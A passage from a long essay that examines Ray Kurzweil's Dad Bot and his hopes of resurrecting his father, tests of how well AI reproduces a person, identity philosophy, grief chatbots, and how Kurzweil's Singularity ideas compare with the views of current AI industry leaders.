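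Kurzweil calls the result the Dad Bot, and the family also calls it Fredbot. His daughter Amy explains in their podcast conversation, *Simulation = Memory + Emotion* (Kurzweil and Kurzweil), that the bot "does not create new language" but picks out passages that Fredric wrote. It can't invent opinions for him, but it also can't answer anything he never wrote about, and it can quote him out of context. Less precise accounts make it sound like ChatGPT. *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents* (Kushner, 2023) describes the underlying project as a large language model, and Stanford Magazine's *Hello Again* (2024) predicts that the bot will write in Fredric's voice.

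Ray asked the bot what his father loved most about music, and it answered "The connection to human feelings". When Amy asked the same thing, its reply began "Melody, the element which makes the most direct appeal" and added that people remember melody. That is a music teacher's remark about audiences, and it doesn't show what Fredric loved. Ray also asked about the meaning of life. The bot answered "Love", which software should easily find in a collection that includes love letters.

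Kurzweil told Kushner in 2023 that the exchange with the bot of his father "felt a lot like talking to him". By 2024 he was describing it as "a little bit like talking to him", which PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* takes as an admission that it wasn't like talking to him. He has also said that the bot was more interesting than his father, who would have wanted to discuss where to seat a choir and how to pay for it. That difference is evidence against a close likeness.

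Amy told NPR that the technology is already outdated. A current language model could read the same papers and write new sentences in Fredric's style. After reading him for years, she had done something similar by hand for her book, inventing lines he might have said. This worried her because the living people in her books can correct her and he can't.

### The plan for the whole man

In 2009 Kurzweil described the plan to Kushner. An AI would send nanobots to the grave to collect bone or teeth and extract DNA. Other nanobots would enter the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who remembered Fredric, and read out their memories. The AI would combine the DNA and memories with the contents of the boxes. The new Fredric might be a virtual-reality avatar at first and a working robot later, and Kurzweil has since suggested a biological body grown from the DNA. He conceded to Kushner that the result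 might not be the father he mourns, but thought it would be worth having anyway. When Kushner asked what he would say first, Kurzweil paused, then told the empty chair that he had gone on to make musical sounds by computer, as he and his father had once discussed.

Getting the DNA is the most realistic step, since scientists have sequenced genomes from bones tens of thousands of years old and Fredric's grave dates from 1970. But DNA is also the least useful material for bringing him back. His genome held about 6 billion bits, set at conception, and nothing he learned changed its sequence. Identical twins start with practically the same genome but don't share memories. A person grown from Fredric's DNA would be his genetic twin, born much later, without his memories or his ability to play the piano.

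Kurzweil can remember how his father seemed to him as a boy, but not what his father was thinking. Anyone who was 20 when Fredric died is now about 76, so fewer people who knew him are alive each year. Their memories of him are more than fifty years old, as are Kurzweil's, and may be wrong in ways they can't detect. The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard about the *Challenger* disaster, first on the following morning and again almost three years later. Of the 44 who answered both times, 11 got every major detail wrong the second time, and many were confident about their mistakes.

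### How much of a person fits in 50 boxes?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that human memory can hold about 10¹³ bits. He assumes that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of a subject, that these make up 1% of everything the expert knows, and that each chunk takes a million bits to store.

If each of the 50 boxes holds 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters each, the boxes contain 250 million characters. At eight bits per character, that is 2 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.02% of Kurzweil's figure.

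Even this estimate is generous. Fredric would have had to write eight or nine pages a day for forty years to fill 125,000 pages, and the boxes also contain bills and presumably letters from other people. English text is repetitive enough that good compression reduces it to about one bit per character. The family digitised "thousands" of documents for the bot, which might mean 5,000 pages.

The size of memory itself is also uncertain. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated, from experiments on how fast people learn and forget, that a person retains about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, one ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

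| What the papers hold | Bits | Share of Kurzweil's 10¹³ | Share of Landauer's 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 full boxes, eight bits per character | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.02% | 200% |
| 50 full boxes, compressed | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 0.0025% | 25% |
| 5,000 digitised pages, eight bits per character | 8 × 10⁷ | 0.0008% | 8% |

Counting bits treats them all as equally useful, so Landauer's figure leads to the absurd result that boxes full of bills could hold twice as much as Fredric ever remembered. Much of what Fredric knew was common knowledge, such as the German language or the tunes of Brahms, and a language model could supply that without the boxes. It can't supply anything that only Fredric knew and never wrote down. In the acknowledgments of his latest book, Kurzweil thanks his parents for teaching him the power of ideas on walks in the New York woods, but nobody transcribed what they said on those walks.

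### Who decides whether it is like him?

Kurzweil says the re-creation doesn't have to be complete, as long as it seems right to the people who knew Fredric. He has suggested a Turing test in which they judge whether it passes for Fredric. He accepts that these judges, himself included, have imperfect memories.

This test is close to circular, because Kurzweil would judge the re-creation against the same memories used to build it. Suppose he remembers his father as more patient than Fredric was. The nanobots would copy that memory, the AI would build a patient Fredric, and Kurzweil would find him perfectly lifelike despite the error. Machine-learning researchers avoid this mistake by testing a system on data they kept out of its training.

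Kurzweil could do the same. He could withhold one box of letters from the re-creation, have it reply to the people Fredric was writing to, and compare its replies with the real ones. Or he could leave out one relative's memories and ask that relative to judge the result. Either method could reveal if the re-created Fredric was invented, at least in the parts of his life that other people saw.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on living people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. People don't answer such surveys identically twice, so the researchers had the participants retake it two weeks later. The models matched participants' original answers 85% as well as the participants' own retakes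 did. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same measure.

Two hours of talk therefore raised the score by 14 points over a few facts alone. After the team deleted 80% of each transcript, the score was still 79%. This is encouraging for anyone with only a few boxes of papers, although it may just mean that survey answers are easy to predict.

Later work on such models, which researchers call "digital twins", suggests the second explanation. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia collected answers to more than 500 questions from about 2,000 Americans and built a twin of each person. They then ran 19 studies in which the people and their twins answered new questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only demographic facts. A model can score well by guessing near the average, because most people's answers are close to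 it. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is a better measure of whether the twins capture how people differ from one another. Detailed personal information raised this correlation, but only to an average of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, so the twins were far from re-creations.

An experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett is closer to Fredric's case because it used only writings. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Dennett's books and articles, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. For each question, judges tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, the other four of which came from the model. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than chance.

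GPT-3 is now old, and a current model would surely fool more experts. But Dennett was alive to check the answers, and he was willing to put his name to some of the best and thought a few others were nonsense. Fredric can't check answers given in his name. His son is nearer to an expert than to an ordinary participant, but he strongly wants to be convinced.

### Would it be Fredric?

On Kurzweil's pattern view of identity, an AI that got everything right could be his father, because a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays the same even though the water is always new. He argues that matter can't be what makes someone the same person, because the body constantly replaces it.

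He also raised a difficulty for his own view in 2005. If someone scanned him in his sleep and built an exact copy, the copy would remember his childhood and insist that it was Ray Kurzweil. The original would wake up as usual, and he would not agree to die just because the copy existed. If surgeons instead replaced his brain one tiny piece at a time, using the same artificial parts as the copy's, he would feel like himself throughout and end up physically just like the copy. If gradual replacement preserves him, it is hard to say why copying doesn't.

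Having the same pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person. If the original and the copy were both Ray, they would be one person, yet one can be in Boston while the other is in Vienna. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that identity matters less than people think, and that they should care instead about whether someone with their memories and character carries on. This is probably Kurzweil's best reply, though it means giving up the claim that the copy is literally him.

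Because Fredric is dead, a re-creation would not exist alongside the original. But an AI that could build one re-creation could build two, and each would have the same claim to be him.

The pattern view supports Kurzweil's hope of surviving better than his hope of bringing back his father, because it requires the pattern to continue, and most of Fredric's pattern was in a brain that decayed after he died in 1970. Many slightly different men could have written the same letters and left the same impression on a son. An AI would have to choose one of them, and it could not use anything in the boxes to check its choice.

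In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed rebuilding people from records, which he called reconstructive uploading. He imagined a superintelligence doing this from brain scans, recordings and writings. He thought that if uploading in general preserves a person, a good enough reconstruction could be like waking up after a long sleep. If it doesn't, the result is more like a new twin. Chalmers was more confident about gradual replacement while the person is still alive, which is no longer possible for Fredric.

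Susan Schneider, another philosopher, doubts that even the living would survive the changes Kurzweil wants. She argues that uploading only makes a copy, because a person can't move from a brain to a computer the way a file moves between computers. In her view, a person needs a continuous existence as well as the right pattern, and Fredric's existence ended in 1970. She also objects to merging with AI. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

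Schneider doesn't have a precise answer to how many changes are too many, and people change enormously between the ages of five and eighty without anyone thinking they have died. Kurzweil's usual reassurance, which he gives in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), is a prediction that people who merge with AI won't be able to tell which thoughts come from the machine. Schneider expects that too, so it doesn't answer her worry that people could end their lives this way without noticing.

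Kurzweil also argues that the re-creation could be more like his father than his father would be today. He may well be right if the standard is the man people knew in 1970, since Fredric would now be about 114, and half a century of ageing and new experience would have changed him a great deal. But that likeness is irrelevant to whether Fredric would be back. A photograph taken at twenty looks more like the twenty-year-old than the same person does at eighty, and nobody thinks the photograph is the person. Even a forgetful Fredric of 114 would probably still remember some things about Vienna that he never told anyone.

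### What these bots do for mourners

People can still find comfort in a bot they know is not the dead person. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* discusses the best-known case. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, used a service called Project December to talk to a simulation of her. The reporter Jason Fagone found part of the conversation on Reddit and was struck by how strong the emotional connection was. Barbeau had given the system only a short description and a few of her messages. It is touching that a few hundred words were enough to move him, but it is also a reason to be wary of letting mourners judge likeness.

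There is still little research on such users. Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners for a 2023 study of how people use chatbots in grief. Some had simulated the dead person, while others wanted a listener who never got tired. They generally found the chatbots helpful, for instance for saying things they had left unsaid, and they did not believe the dead had returned. But they had all chosen to use a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the bots help mourners in general or how often they make it harder to accept a death.

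There is slightly more evidence on consent. The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 Americans about a fictional young woman killed in an accident, whose friends and family were thinking of re-creating her digitally. This was acceptable to 58% if she had agreed beforehand and to 3% if she had refused. In 2024 Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of Cambridge argued that the people who will talk to a bot should also have to consent. They imagined a dead parent who had paid for a twenty-year subscription, leaving the children with messages they couldn't stop.

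The Dad Bot avoids the commercial dangers because the family keeps it private and can switch it off. But Fredric never had a chance to agree or refuse. He wrote his love letters for one reader, and his granddaughter typed his papers into a chatbot that can quote them to anyone his son allows to use it.

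## Does he speak for the people who lead AI companies?

Critics of the AI industry like to tell the story of Kurzweil and his father because they think he speaks for the people who run it. He has had very little authority over what those people build, but some real influence on how they think. Several of them now expect human-level AI about as soon as he does. They disagree with him, and with each other, about merging with machines, and only some of them talk about living far longer.

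### What he has done at Google

In July 2012 Kurzweil showed a draft of his book *How to Create a Mind* to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Kurzweil told the Guardian in 2014 that he had wanted Page to invest in a company based on the book's ideas, and that Page suggested he develop them at Google, which had the data. He started there in December 2012, aged 64, in his first job at a company he had not founded. *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012) makes the post sound grander than it was, because Google has many directors of engineering and Kurzweil's job was to run a team working on natural language.

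The team's most widely used work was on Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to an email. Kurzweil didn't invent the feature, which Google Research traces to a request from Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team. Engineers at Google Brain, then the company's main deep-learning group, helped launch it in 2015, according to QCon London's *Speaker* page for one of them. That version read an email and wrote its reply one word at a time, which took a lot of computing. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, describe a replacement that needed less. It turned the message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, did the same for possible replies, and picked the ones that fitted best. They organised the software as a hierarchy, in line with Kurzweil's theory of how the brain handles language.

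The same method produced Talk to Books, which was the basis of the Dad Bot, and Semantris, a word-association game. Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018), in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*, credit 13 people, including themselves, with developing Talk to Books and say two others led the work on the core search technology. The team also gave away its sentence encoders, the programs that turn sentences into numbers. Yang, Cer and colleagues (2020) released versions covering 16 languages, with Kurzweil as the last of 12 authors.

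This research is respectable, but it didn't lead to today's chatbots. In June 2017, weeks after the Smart Reply post, a different group of Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Kurzweil's team soon used the transformer in one of its encoders. But today's chatbots write their answers piece by piece, a method his team had dropped because it needed too much computation.

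Kurzweil's current title is "principal researcher and AI visionary", according to Subsense in September 2026, but other people have directed Google's AI. Jeff Dean took charge of its AI division in 2018. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, in charge. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models. Nolan also reports that Dean left to co-found a company that aims to automate research, including research on machine learning. That aim is closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion than anything Kurzweil's team released. Kurzweil is not among the nine current or former Google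 people Nolan names.

### Who took his ideas seriously?

Kurzweil's clearest influence was on Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his forecast for AGI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted its claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would give people an incentive to find algorithms that could use more of both, and that they probably would. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates.

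Legg's argument starts from Kurzweil's curves. Kurzweil planned to copy the brain from scans, but Legg expected researchers to discover learning methods that scale, which is much closer to what happened. Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 shouldn't count as independent, though, because Legg got his starting assumptions from Kurzweil. Legg has since become more specific. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that by "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do. He expects AI to match the greatest human achievements three to six years after that.

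Kurzweil also had an indirect part in DeepMind's first funding. In 2006 he helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting, and he opened with chess. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that he talked to Thiel at a party about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The reasons given in another *Book review* of Mallaby have to do with investing rather than belief in the Singularity. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was contrarian,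 and he stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Kurzweil's influence on Google's founders is harder to establish. Vance, in Bloomberg Businessweek, calls his work "intellectual red meat for Googlers" and cites Page's 2004 remark, "Imagine your brain being augmented by Google". But Page was picturing a phone that whispers answers, and he may have had that idea without Kurzweil. Search Engine Journal's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil as Director of Engineering* (2012) notes that Google funded Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008 and which, despite its name, mostly sells short courses to executives. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Google later gave it about $1.5 million a year, then stopped. The annual sum was small for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, took in that much revenue roughly every seven minutes in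 2017.

The endorsements on his books are even weaker evidence. Bill Gates called him "the best person I know at predicting the future of ...". On the cover of Kurzweil's latest book, Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, writes that few people have done as much as Kurzweil to shape how the world thinks about AI. A year earlier, in his book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman had called the debate over whether and when the Singularity will come "a colossal red herring".

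### They use his word, but not his meaning

Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029 was once an outlier. In his latest book he notes that forecasters on Metaculus have at times expected it as early as 2026, and jokes that this puts him in the "slow-timelines camp". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

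Several of them also say that the Singularity is close or under way. Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that Google had debated the line beforehand, and that it followed more than two hours of product announcements. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity". In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was finally thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Fortune (2026) used Kurzweil's 2005 book to explain the Singularity to its readers.

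By Kurzweil's own definition, though, the Singularity can't have begun, because Subsense is still experimenting on mice. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that share the name. Kurzweil's is accelerating change, which follows smooth curves that let people predict when future advances will arrive. Vernor Vinge's is an event horizon, beyond which nobody can predict anything because the minds in charge are smarter than ours. Good's is the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky pointed out that these ideas can contradict each other. If Vinge is right about the horizon, Kurzweil can't extend his curves past it to 2045.

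Altman mixes all three in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but also described one long, smooth exponential curve and wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". Amodei doesn't use "the Singularity" for his own view. He uses it for the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he rejects because experiments, laws and human habits all take time.

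### Merging with AI, and losing control of it

Altman is the closest to Kurzweil on merging. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he argued that it had already begun with phones and social media, and reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put it between 2025 and 2075. He wanted a merge because he expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict, and he called it "probably our best-case scenario". Kurzweil, by contrast, insists that people are "not in competition with AI" in the end. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026 it raised about $250 million from OpenAI and others, nine times what Subsense has raised.

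Suleyman wants nearly the opposite. Since 2025 he has argued for what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which would stay under human control and serve people. In Fortune's collection of views on the Singularity, he insists that AIs are not conscious and must not become so, which would rule out a conscious re-creation of Fredric Kurzweil.

The gap between Kurzweil and these leaders is wider on the risk of catastrophe. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Amodei said in 2025 he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly. Hassabis fears a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and wants regulation that can keep up, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Altman told Fortune he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment, the problem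 of making AI act on human values.

Kurzweil's latest book has a chapter called "Peril", and in its introduction he concedes that if humanity fails to handle these technologies, "our very survival is in question". He also opposed the six-month pause in AI training that an open letter proposed in 2023, because the terms were vague and anyone who complied might fall behind. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign that letter either. He differs from them in what reassures him. He told Fortune that AI is "a way of us expanding who we are", and if AI is part of humanity, humanity has no separate party to lose control to.

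Kurzweil's own dates undermine his reassurance that people will merge with AI, because they put human-level AI before any link between it and people's brains. For several years, AI would be smarter than people without being part of them, and those are the years that worry the companies' leaders. Legg, who owes Kurzweil the most, accepted his forecast but not his reassurance. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. The company's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, agreed to work only part-time because he feared harming his career.

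### Do they want to live forever?

Altman invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He also joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that planned to preserve customers' brains with the method used on the prize-winning pig, which would kill them. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review, in words Kurzweil could have used, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

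Page shared at least part of Kurzweil's wish. In 2013 Google set up Calico, a company that studies ageing, and Page told Time he was struck by how little a cure for cancer would add to average life expectancy. Hassabis talks mainly about disease. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases and people exploring the galaxy.

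Like Kurzweil, Amodei lost his father young, to a rare illness in 2006. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a new treatment made the disease mostly curable within about four years. He concluded that faster science saves lives, and he has no plan to bring his father back.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, so it could double again, to 150. Escape velocity might then follow, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. Taken literally, this is bolder than anything Kurzweil predicts for the same period. Adding 75 years to life expectancy in a decade would mean gaining seven and a half years per year, while escape velocity requires only one. Amodei acknowledges that the earlier doubling came mostly from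 preventing early deaths. He also understands why trials would be slow, and suggests that the most important need is a reliable measure of ageing, so that researchers don't have to wait for people to die. Nobody has yet validated such a measure well enough to replace long trials.

In the same essay, Amodei keeps a good deal of Kurzweil's forecast but tries hard not to sound like him. He complains about AI company leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He also leaves out mind uploading, which he thinks is possible in principle but too difficult for the decade he describes.

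### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued at length that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those apocalypses, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to entering it in new, purified bodies.

Kurzweil fits this very well. He writes of minds "no longer shackled to what genetics provides", and he wants to raise his father from the dead. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and the first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, people merge with AI. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows. He answered "Not yet" when asked in the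 documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) whether God exists.

Other critics extend the comparison from Kurzweil to the industry. In 2010 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called belief in the Singularity "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", and wrote that books about it were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the race to build AGI grew out of a bundle of linked ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes singularitarianism (the S), transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle back to eugenics, and object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

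In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the journalist and astrophysicist Adam Becker opens the chapter on the Singularity with Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father. Becker criticizes what he calls an ideology of technological salvation. He says it reduces every problem to a technical one, makes money for those who hold it, and promises escape from every limit, including death.

Kurzweil answered an early version of the charge in a 2005 book. He admitted that his views resemble a religion but said he had come to them by charting trends for his inventions, not by looking for a substitute for faith. That is believable, since he made the charts long before he wrote about immortality. But the book also includes a conversation in which Gates tells him that his optimism is "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil replies that "we need a new religion", because the old ones mainly taught people to accept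 death.

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true. In 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease gone. Jenner also had evidence, because his vaccinated patients had not caught smallpox. Readers should ask Kurzweil for the same kind of evidence, which he has for the falling price of computing but not for nanobots. His longing for his father is a good reason to check his work on death and resurrection closely, but it doesn't affect whether an AI model can write code.

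The religious archetype is a fair portrait of Kurzweil and partly fits Altman, but it is a poor guide to Suleyman. It also fits Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who told the podcaster Liron Shapira that beneficial AGI could "cure aging and death and scarcity", though Goertzel doesn't run one of the leading companies. The archetype can also distract from plainer motives, such as money and power, which don't depend on Kurzweil's ideas. When Page predicted a coming "time of abundance", Lanier joked to Dowd in *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014) that only Page would have a secure job, because "He owns the damn Cloud computer".

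The archetype is least useful for predicting what people will do. Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Summit, has signed up for cryonics and introduced DeepMind's founders to their investor. But in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. Gebru and Torres would answer that he and Altman belong to the same bundle, since both believe that AGI will decide the fate of humanity. That may be so, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop Altman from building it.
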